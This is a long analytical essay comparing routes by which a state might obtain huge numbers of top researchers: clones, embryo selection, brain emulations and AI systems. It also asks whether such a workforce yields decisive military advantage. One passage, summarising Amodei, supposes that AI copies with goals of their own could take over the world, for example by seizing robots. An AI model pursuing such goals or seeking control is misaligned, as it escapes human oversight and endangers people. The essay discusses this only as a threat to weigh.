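# What a State Gains from a Vast Supply of Exceptional Researchers: Consequences for Research and Military Competition

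## The idea of a state with a vast supply of exceptional researchers

States compete partly through research, and governments have long tried to secure more and better scientists than their rivals. Several writers have asked what a state could do with tens of thousands, or millions, of researchers as able as the best who have lived. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, gave one of the most concrete versions of this idea in *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), a short post on the web forum LessWrong.

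### Dai's proposal and its price

Dai's model researcher was John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis and shaped the design of early electronic computers. Dai imagined three levels of workforce. At the lowest, a state raises 100,000 clones with von Neumann's ability from birth to work together towards a chosen goal. The middle level has 10 billion brain emulations of him, each running at ten times human speed. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. The highest level has 10^20 emulations running at a thousand times human speed. Dai suggested that the clones might take building the emulations as their goal, which would start a feedback loop in which researchers improve the means of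 making more researchers.

Dai was addressing people who doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was possible. Much speculation about advanced AI rested on this idea, in which a machine improves its own design, uses the improvement to make the next one faster, and soon leaves human beings far behind. Dai wanted to show that a group could still steer the future without such an explosion. Any nation that paid for the clones, he wrote, would have "a reasonable chance of obtaining an insurmountable lead" in the technologies that matter most. The size of the lead was essential to his argument. He explained to a reader that an explosion could let a state turn a narrow win in the race to brain emulation into a big one, but that without an explosion the state has to win by a large margin, or its rivals will catch up and the result will be more competition.

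Dai estimated that the clones would cost $10 million each and about $100 billion in total, which he compared with the Apollo programme and with a quarter of one per cent of the world's annual output. The total is too low by a factor of ten, because 100,000 clones at that price would cost $1 trillion. $100 billion would pay for 10,000, the number Dai mentioned in his replies to readers, so he may have had that number in mind when he worked out the price.

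The correction undermines the comparison with Apollo but only slightly weakens the argument. Spread over a twenty-year upbringing, $1 trillion is $50 billion a year. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, puts the US Defense Department's spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion for 2025. A large state could pay for either number of clones, if cloning worked and the clones matched the original.

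One reader asked why the world's many educated people did not already amount to a superintelligence, and another thought that, based on population alone, more people of von Neumann's level were probably alive now than in his day. Dai gave two reasons for copying one man instead. Clones with the same upbringing would share values and goals, so they would waste less effort on coordination. He also believed that ability falls off steeply, so that the 10,000th most intelligent person in the world produces much less than the first. His evidence was that very few people have a list of achievements on Wikipedia nearly as long as von Neumann's. This is weak evidence, because the length of such a list also depends on how much was left to discover in a field when the person entered it. But Dai's argument did not depend on this claim, because he said that if he was wrong, he would be happy to gather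 the 10,000 most able living people and set them to work.

A bigger gap is that Dai gave a price for the workforce but did not estimate how much faster it would advance technology, or what rival states would do in the two decades before the clones grew up.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar state with machines in place of clones. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state and having to assess a "country of geniuses" that appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call it the most serious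 threat in a century, and possibly ever.

The inhabitants stand for copies of an AI system. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments. He estimates that the computers used to train such a system could then run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on unrelated tasks or as a team, but he says the physical world may respond too slowly for the copies to use all that speed. Economists would call this a bottleneck, an input such as experiments, materials or factories that limits output however many researchers there are.

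Amodei wants the adviser to consider five dangers. The one closest to Dai's proposal is that an existing power, such as a dictator, built the country and controls it, and could use it to dominate everyone else. Another is that the country has goals of its own. Its inhabitants might be anything from obedient to "strange and alien in their motivations". Dai dealt with this difficulty by supposing that the state would indoctrinate its clones from birth, but one of his readers replied that doing this very reliably sounded more fantastical than enhancing their intelligence. A state gains from its researchers only as far as they work for it, and Amodei and Dai mostly assume that they will when describing the gains.

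Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He considers the best counterargument to be that AI systems have no bodies, and answers that they could take control of existing robots, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of their own. His answer is thin on building a fleet, because even a better robot design needs factories. Amodei runs a company that builds the systems he describes. He concedes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

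Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, considered a much more modest case than 10 billion von Neumanns. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. The testimony was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. He expected even a million such programmers to upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

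### Number, ability and speed

These proposals differ in how many researchers they suppose, how able the researchers are and how fast they work.

| Proposal | Number | Ability | Speed (human = 1) | Number × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, clones | 100,000 | von Neumann | 1 | 100,000 |
| Dai, first emulations | 10 billion | von Neumann | 10 | 100 billion |
| Dai, later emulations | 10^20 | von Neumann | 1,000 | 10^23 |
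| Amodei | 50 million | above any Nobel laureate | 10 | 500 million |
| Mitre | 1 million | top 1 per cent of programmers | not stated | – |

Effective research labour combines the three properties by multiplying the number of researchers by their ability and working speed, and is measured in ordinary researchers. Suppose a state has 1,000 researchers, each of whom would do the work of five ordinary researchers at normal speed but runs at ten times that speed. Its effective research labour is 1,000 × 5 × 10, or 50,000, the same as that of a rival with 50,000 ordinary researchers.

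The two workforces would still be good at different things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a mind that does what a human does but faster, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind that can do things humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra people help when a task splits into parts they can work on at once, and even then they have to communicate. This suggests that a fast workforce can generally do whatever a comparable large one can. The exception the guide names is that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. This advantage would be weaker for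 Dai's clones, because the shared upbringing that makes them easy to coordinate would also tend to give them the same blind spots.

Ability is the hardest of the three to quantify. Rating a researcher at five makes sense if five ordinary people could have done the same work in the same time. But the rating loses its meaning if von Neumann could prove a theorem that no team of ordinary mathematicians would ever reach. Estimates of effective research labour are therefore less reliable for work where genius is supposed to matter than for routine work.

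The figure also does not measure progress. The useful unit for progress is the baseline-year, which is the progress that research would make in one calendar year without the added researchers. If a field moves ten times as fast as it otherwise would, it covers ten baseline-years in each calendar year and a hundred in a decade. Neither Dai nor Amodei settles whether a tenfold rise in labour would make research move ten times as fast.

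### From researchers to lasting advantage

Dai gets from a workforce to a lead in technology, and from there to a large measure of control over the future, in a single sentence. The argument needs four claims, and each of them could fail while the others held:

1. Supply: the state obtains the researchers, keeps them working for it, and ends up with far more effective research labour than its rivals.
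2. Discovery: the added labour yields many baseline-years of progress in each calendar year, in fields that matter for military power.
3. Fielded weapons: the state turns the discoveries into equipment that its forces have in quantity and know how to use.
4. Lasting advantage: the equipment lets the state prevail over its rivals, who fail to copy it, counter it or deter its use.

Pruet and colleagues give an example that covers most of this chain. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a hundred years of progress at the earlier pace. Nuclear-armed states rely on missile submarines because they are so hard to find. The United States would still be bringing its new Columbia class into service when the science of detecting submarines was already decades ahead of what its planners had expected. The example covers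 only the science, and a rival navy would still have to manufacture the sensors, spread them over an ocean and trust the readings enough to act on them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, held that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and less on the technology.

Critics have raised doubts about each step that follows the supply of researchers. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale's series on what one actor could do with far superior AI, collects several of these doubts. A new weapon may require power, physical experiments and other slow or costly inputs as well as intelligence. It may fit badly into existing forces, or fail outside the laboratory. The victim of even a devastating attack might still launch a few nuclear weapons. Secrets also leak, so the leader's advantage may spread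 to others before the leader can use it.

The chain ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, where it meant a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already described what such domination might lead to, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A decisive strategic advantage must be both large and lasting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) includes both requirements when it describes states that expect an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage from reaching AGI first. Neither guarantees the other, since a state can be overwhelmingly stronger for three years and then lose its lead, or stay ahead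 for a century without ever being strong enough to dictate terms.

No fixed number of baseline-years makes a lead decisive, because that depends on what the other side can still do in response. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, notes that a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

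Pimpale proposes a more practical test. An actor has the advantage if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and might plausibly be willing to. Bostrom left willingness out of his definition. Pimpale argues that a weapon a government would never use does not frighten anyone for long. But governments change, and a rival planning its defences will look at what the weapon can do. It is clearer to ask about ability first and treat willingness as a further condition.

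### A wonder weapon or a broad shift in power

A research lead could produce military advantage in two different ways, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. Mitre distinguishes them in his testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

A "wonder weapon" is a capability that appears suddenly and is decisive on its own. Mitre's example is software so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives other candidates, such as a system that reveals the location of an adversary's nuclear arsenal or one that outthinks human commanders, and notes that nobody can say in advance exactly what such a weapon would look like. A state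 taking this route needs only one or a few of the right discoveries, but it also needs surprise. Software suits this route best because a cyberweapon, as Pimpale remarks, needs only a computer, and writing software is what a million tireless programmers would be doing.

Mitre uses "systemic shift" to mean a change in the instruments of national power as a whole. New technology might favour hiding over searching, cheap mass over precision, or dispersed command over central command, and the states best placed to exploit the change would gain influence. To benefit in this way, a state needs a steady flow of discoveries, an economy that can use them and armed forces willing to reorganise, rather than a single decisive invention. Pruet and colleagues think this route has more historical support, because general-purpose advances and long-run economic growth have often changed the balance of power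 more than particular weapons have. They cite the marine chronometer, which its makers intended for merchant shipping but which let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

Mitre treats a broad shift in power, and not just a wonder weapon, as a possible source of decisive advantage. According to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an American defence research programme's summary of a talk he gave that June, the first nation to adopt and deploy AGI successfully might gain a decisive strategic advantage through a seismic shift in global power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that such a shift could be decisive. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he contends that even a state with massive economic and conventional military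 advantages could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons.

Mitre takes the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on the history of military innovation to show that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. If that is right, a state with 100,000 researchers as able as John von Neumann but a rigid army could lose ground to a rival that reads the published results and reorganises its forces faster.

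## Human routes: recruitment, embryo selection and cloning

A state that wants more exceptional researchers can recruit people who are already alive or try to have more of them born through embryo selection or cloning. Recruitment takes months or years, while embryo selection and cloning take a generation, and their results depend on how well anyone can predict or copy ability.

### Recruitment and education

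China had about 2.4 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2021 and the United States roughly 1.6 million, according to the OECD. China's universities awarded about 82,000 doctorates in 2022, according to its education ministry, and American universities nearly 58,000, according to the National Science Foundation. Both totals include the humanities. Dai's 100,000 clones would be a small addition to these numbers, so the case for them depends almost entirely on their ability.

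Both countries could train more ordinary researchers, and China has more room to do so. Fewer than two in every thousand people in China are researchers, compared with nearly five in the United States. At the American proportion, China would have almost 7 million researchers, nearly three times as many as it had in 2021. But a doctorate takes about five years, and the state would also have to pay salaries and fund laboratories. If most of the people best suited to research already choose it, the recruits would probably be less able on average than the existing workforce.

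Recruiting the most able people is a separate and cheaper task. *Taking Clones Seriously*, an online post arguing that someone should study whether cloning great scientists is worthwhile, drew several replies that suggested recruitment. One reader asked how cloning would compare with hiring the top 100 contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad every year for twenty years, which would bring in 2,000 people. Another proposed paying brilliant AI researchers a million dollars a year to switch fields. Such recruits could start almost at once, and hiring a scientist from a rival state also weakens that state.

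Recruitment has limits that money cannot remove. Most people of this calibre already do valuable work, which stops when they move. This loss matters less to a state that wants weapons than to the world as a whole, since the state may accept less advertising software in exchange for better sensors. Recruitment also cannot increase the number of such people in the world, or supply researchers more able than the best already alive.

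### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. IQ tests are scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. The expected gain from selection is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted scores, multiplied by how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws is above the mean on average. That number is 0.56 for the best of two draws and 1.54 for the best of ten.

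Shulman and Bostrom put the standard deviation among sibling embryos at 7.5 IQ points. That figure follows if genetic differences whose effects add up account for half the variance in IQ across the population, and the variance in those differences is half as large among siblings as in the population (15² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5²). They also assumed that a score could capture all of this variation, which no score could do in 2014 or can do now. The table below repeats their estimated gains for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos, adds a row for five, and applies the same formula to weaker scores. A score that explains a share *R* of the variance in IQ through the child's own genes produces a standard deviation of 15 × √(*R*/2) among siblings.

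| Embryos | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain if the score explains 19% | Gain if it explains 14% | Gain if it explains 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, because each further improvement on the best so far is rarer and usually smaller.

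*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a geneticist, is the source of the lower two percentages. It uses 14 per cent, from a large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022), as the upper limit on what a score of the usual kind could explain, and 4.9 per cent as what the scores available at the time did explain. At 14 per cent, a simulation of 100,000 families gave a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos, in line with the formula. For comparison, the essay notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later.

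The 19 per cent is a company's claim. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, announced a score that it said separates the best and worst of ten embryos by 14.3 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that it is more useful to compare the best embryo with an average one, which halves the gain to about 7 points. With five embryos the gain is about 5 points. These gains are about double those Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* in 2019, which were 3 points for ten embryos and 2.5 for five.

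Nucleus correctly calculates that 19 per cent gives 7.1 points, so the dispute is over the 19 per cent. That figure is higher than the essay's supposed ceiling, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Nucleus tested its score on siblings who had taken a 13-question test lasting a few minutes, and then adjusted upwards for the test's unreliability. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because choosing an embryo affects the child's ability and not the noise in a short test, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of that noise. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that the company's evidence did not establish that the service could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

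Independent research gives a lower figure. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that a combined score explained 12 per cent of the variance in general ability at age 25. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then gain at most 5.7 IQ points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because differences in scores among unrelated people partly reflect family advantages that siblings share. There is less evidence from embryos themselves. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores in families and embryos and found that the differences between embryos were usually modest.

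Losses during IVF reduce the gain from embryo selection. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, the median patient has about five embryos, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the genetic scores available in 2016 and records from two groups of patients, the analysis estimated a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points after these losses.

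Parents can nevertheless buy the service now. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists four companies that rank embryos by predicted traits and calls the technology dangerously underregulated. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that one of the four, Herasight, screens for IQ as well as health risks. A full cycle costs $50,000 to $200,000, and City News Service's *Super babies?* cites an estimate that hundreds of screened children had been born by 2025. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for American fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

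Even by Nucleus's own figure, embryo selection would give a state few additional exceptional researchers. If IQ follows the normal bell curve that far from the average, about 3 in every 100,000 children would have an IQ of at least 160, four standard deviations above average, without selection. If each child were the best of ten embryos by Nucleus's score, about 14 in every 100,000 would. At that rate, a state would have to screen embryos for some 70 million births to get 10,000 such people, and the United States has fewer than 4 million births a year.

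### Larger batches and repeated selection

Two other techniques could change this calculation. The first would turn skin or blood cells into eggs, so a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Researchers have produced healthy mice this way, but not people.

The second, iterated embryo selection, would repeat the choice over several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their cells into new sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Each cycle would take months instead of the twenty or thirty years of a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos each time would yield a gain of at most 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. They give upper limits because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds.

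A gain of 65 IQ points would make an average child more able than almost anyone alive. The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, is making sperm and eggs from embryonic stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guessed that the technique was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. A genetic score built from people within the normal range may also predict poorly when used to select far beyond it, and nobody would know until the children grew up.

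### Cloning

Cloning copies the genes of someone who has already shown great ability, so it doesn't rely on prediction. Technicians would replace the DNA in an egg or embryo with DNA from one of the donor's cells, then implant the resulting embryo. The child would be an identical twin of the donor, born decades later.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, and many jurisdictions forbid it. One reader of *Modest Superintelligences* warned in 2012 that the method used for Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. John von Neumann is an especially bad candidate because he died in 1957 and, as a contributor to the discussion of *Taking Clones Seriously* observed, current methods need a living donor.

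Even if cloning worked safely, clones of an exceptional researcher would on average be less able than the donor. Anyone at the extreme of a trait has probably had both unusual genes and unusual luck in their upbringing and in chance events as their brain developed. A clone would have the same genes, but its luck would usually be more ordinary.

If genes account for 80 per cent of the variance in a trait and the donor is five standard deviations above average, the calculation runs as follows:

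1. The best estimate of the genes' contribution is 0.8 × 5, or +4.0. The other +1.0 was luck.
2. A clone's own luck averages zero, so the clones average +4.0.
3. The clones' luck has a variance of 0.2. The estimate of the donor's genes is also uncertain, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Together these make 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6.
4. The donor is therefore 1.0 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, of these standard deviations above the average clone, and about 5 per cent of clones would match or exceed the donor.

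Clones of one person all have the same genes, so any error in judging those genes would apply to every clone. If luck contributed more to von Neumann's ability than estimated, all his clones would be less able than expected. A prudent state would therefore clone several people.

A commenter on *Taking Clones Seriously* did this calculation for von Neumann and got an average of +4.47, a spread of 0.44 and a match rate of 12 per cent. The average should be +4.0, but the commenter multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.8 (0.894) instead of by 0.8. The commenter's own explanation, that the trait should fall back towards the average by 20 per cent, also leads to 4.0. The figure of 4.47 measures how exceptional the donor's genes are compared only with other people's genes, which vary less than the trait does, so it has to be multiplied by 0.894 again to give the result for the trait. The spread of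 0.44 is too small because it includes only the clones' luck and leaves out the uncertainty about the donor's genes.

One reader of *Modest Superintelligences* made the same mistake, and another corrected it. Both assumed that genes account for half the variance and started with a person six standard deviations above the mean, roughly one in a billion. The first calculated that the typical clone would be at +4.2, or one in 90,000. The second replied that this figure described only the clone's genes, and that the clone's ability would be +3, or about one in 750.

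These results depend heavily on the assumed heritability of 80 per cent. *Charting the cognitive development of children* cites twin-based estimates of 41 per cent at age 9 and 66 per cent at age 17. At 66 per cent, clones of a donor at +5 would average only +3.3, and about 1 per cent would match the donor.

Even a 5 per cent chance of reaching +5 is remarkable when only about one person in 3.5 million does. But the average clone would be at +4, a level that about one person in 31,600 reaches or exceeds. That is some 10,000 people in a country of 330 million, including children and retired people. The slip understates the competition clones would face from them, because only about 1,300 people would be at or above +4.47.

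Only about half of the clones would reach +4. A programme of 10,000 clones would therefore add about 5,000 people at this level after a generation. A country the size of the United States already has about 10,000. Dai's 100,000 clones would add about 50,000, five times the existing number and more than recruitment at home could ever supply. But recruitment is much faster and probably cheaper. The $10 million that Dai allowed for each clone would pay an existing scientist a million dollars a year for ten years. The main difficulty with recruitment is finding the right people, because no country tests everyone accurately enough to identify those at +4.

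Breeding from two exceptional people might produce outstanding individuals more often than cloning one. One contributor to the discussion of *Taking Clones Seriously* argued that implanting embryos from two high achievers in surrogate mothers is already feasible and would serve a state better, because siblings differ more than clones do. If both parents are at +5 and genetic effects simply add up, their children would average +4.0, as clones would, but with a spread of about 0.82, so 11 per cent would reach +5, compared with 5 per cent of clones. Another commenter replied that the second parent would usually be less exceptional than the first and would pull the average down.

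### Test scores and scientific achievement

All these figures describe a measured trait such as IQ, but the state wants discoveries. The same commenter called IQ "the consolation prize", because researchers can measure it but cannot easily measure what they care about. Patents illustrate this difficulty, since most people have none and few of Einstein's more than 50 were connected with the work that made him famous.

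Great achievement may require several traits together, such as intelligence, persistence, taste in problems and the confidence to ignore other people's opinions. If it depends on a particular combination of genes, having a child with someone else will usually break up that combination, and choosing embryos by a genetic score for IQ will not restore it, whereas cloning would preserve it. This is the best scientific argument for cloning over the alternatives, but it remains a hypothesis. Identical twins and eminent people are both rare, so there are very few cases to test it on.

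Luck also includes circumstances that no state can repeat. Von Neumann began his career when quantum mechanics was new and modern computers did not exist. A clone of him born in 2030 would face different open problems, and might prefer another field, such as music.

### The delay before the first results

A child conceived today will not do serious research for about 25 years. Von Neumann, a prodigy, took his doctorate at 22, and the typical American doctoral student finishes after turning 30. Embryo selection could start immediately, so a programme launched in 2027 might produce its first researchers in the early 2050s. If the state spent ten years making cloning acceptably safe, the first cloned researchers would start work in the early 2060s. Iterated selection would take at least as long as cloning.

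The programme would also need continued support from governments that had not started it, and would have to pay for a whole generation before learning whether it had worked. It could not speed this up by raising the children in institutions, which works very badly for babies, as one commenter on *Taking Clones Seriously* pointed out, so 100,000 children would need roughly 100,000 families.

These routes also leave working speed unchanged, so bred or cloned researchers add to effective research labour only through their number and ability.

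### Breeding people for a state

The simplest objection to cloning is medical. A state that used present methods would knowingly cause deaths and disabilities in order to get scientists. Safer methods would remove this objection, but someone would still have to be the first human subject.

Other objections would remain even if the procedure were safe. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that genetic engineering erodes our appreciation of human powers as gifts. Biberman (2023), in *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, takes up his argument and links this erosion to a loss of humility, responsibility and solidarity. A common reply is that parents already try to shape their children and should be free to decide how. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of editing genes, came to believe that such decisions should be left to individuals. That reply supports parents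 who want a healthy or clever child, but it does not justify a government choosing a child's genes, upbringing and career for its own purposes.

Defenders of cloning can also argue that creating a clone does not wrong it, since its only alternative was never to exist. Derek Parfit called the puzzle behind this argument the non-identity problem. But the argument does not justify what the state does after creating the child, and Dai's plan included indoctrination from birth, which one of his readers said sounded "totalitarian". The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off the choices a child will later be entitled to make. Raising someone to serve one project for life clearly violates that right.

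A participant in the discussion of *Taking Clones Seriously* offered a more humane version, in which ordinary adoptive parents raise each clone without knowing whose copy it is. If cloning were safe, this version would be hard to fault. But it removes most of the state's advantage, because the plan requires control over the researchers, and a child raised to choose freely may choose not to work on weapons, or may emigrate. Another reader made the same point by asking how likely a clone of a leading AI safety researcher would be to work on AI safety.

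### Claims of a genetic arms race

Some writers expect states to compete in genetic enhancement despite objections. Metzl, in *The designer baby debate could start a war*, imagines the leader of a country that has banned it while others go ahead. The leader can accept falling behind, lift the ban, or try to make other countries stop, at first by persuasion and sanctions and perhaps eventually by force. To enforce the ban at home, officials would have to test travellers' genes and pregnant women at the border, and Metzl thinks that doing this properly would require a police state. Biberman describes the wider problem as a security dilemma, in which each state arms because it feels unsafe and so makes the others less safe.

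In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Bill Drexel argues that China could take the lead. He cites its large collections of genetic data, official talk of improving "population quality" and a project by the genomics company BGI to find the genetic basis of IQ. He also reports that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first praised He Jiankui's 2018 experiment, which produced the first gene-edited children. The government later imprisoned him. Drexel's evidence shows ambition and a tolerance for risky experiments, but not that China has a programme to breed scientists.

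The gains now available are too small to justify such a race. A state that ignored embryo selection for ten years would give up a few IQ points per screened child, though the figure is disputed, and it could buy the same service from the same companies once the evidence improved. Iterated selection would matter more if it worked, because a state that started ten years late would get its first researchers ten years late, and money could not make them grow up faster. Even then, rivals would have about 25 years between the first births and the first discoveries to notice the children and respond.

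## Digital routes: brain emulations and AI systems

A digital researcher could be an emulation of a particular person's brain or an AI system. The state pays to train the program once and can then copy it, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. The size of the workforce depends on the state's computing power, so it can grow as fast as new data centres open. A state that bred or cloned its researchers would wait about 25 years for the first of them to start work, and would have to raise every later one from birth too.

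Software also makes failed attempts cheap. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which could break codes. Each earns $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. They estimate that an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, the system would be the better buy even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed. But this comparison holds only for problems where checking an answer costs almost nothing. The attempts must also be independent, and a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail a million times in the same way.

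### How brain emulation would work

After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps for emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Software would trace the neurons and their connections from slice to slice, and scientists would estimate how each one behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model, linked to a simulated body and surroundings.

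Reproducing intelligence this way would not require understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a complete description of the brain's parts, and of the rules by which they change from moment to moment, would be enough. The model would have to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. A state that wanted a great scientist's help with new problems would need the emulation.

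The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirement for several levels of detail, and the year when a $1 million computer would meet each one. Their dates are earlier if computing power per dollar grows at the pace of supercomputers, and later if it grows at the pace of ordinary computers.

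| What the model includes | Operations per second | Year a $1 million computer could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons that send pulses to each other | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Proteins inside the neurons | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

They concluded that if simulating electrical activity is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. In the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 operations per second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Large clusters of AI chips can already run simplified simulations approaching that scale, but these do not copy any particular person's brain because nobody has the data needed to do so.

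### What is missing

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and the largest piece anyone has mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm studies to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to roughly $100 billion, the sum Dai allowed for his clones.

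That projection depends on automating the correction of tracing errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave. Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but little of its chemistry. Recordings of living brains could supply some of the missing information, but no one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. Scientists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades, but this has not been enough to emulate it fully. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post whose author worked with an AI model, notes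 that the most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces its basic movements but cannot learn.

Learning is essential for research. Connections in a living brain strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over minutes to weeks, and neuroscientists understand the rules for these changes much less well than the rules for sending signals. An emulation that left out these changes might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it could not remember yesterday's experiment. One with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then drift from the original person's character and judgement.

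Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The forum post predicts that AGI will arrive first. According to the post, a human emulation would take at least about a year even with help from AI far more capable than people, because preparing tissue and testing the method on animals take time. A state that could obtain emulations would therefore probably already have capable AI researchers. It could not emulate von Neumann, because nobody preserved his brain for scanning.

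### The same worker many times over

Emulation remains worth studying because its literature contains the most detailed thinking about a workforce of copies. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that emulations, or "ems", would arrive before comparable AI. He predicted that employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would descend from a few hundred originals. Competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running one, and the economy might double in size every month or so. AI now looks likely to arrive first, but his reasoning about copies and wages would apply to any worker that is software.

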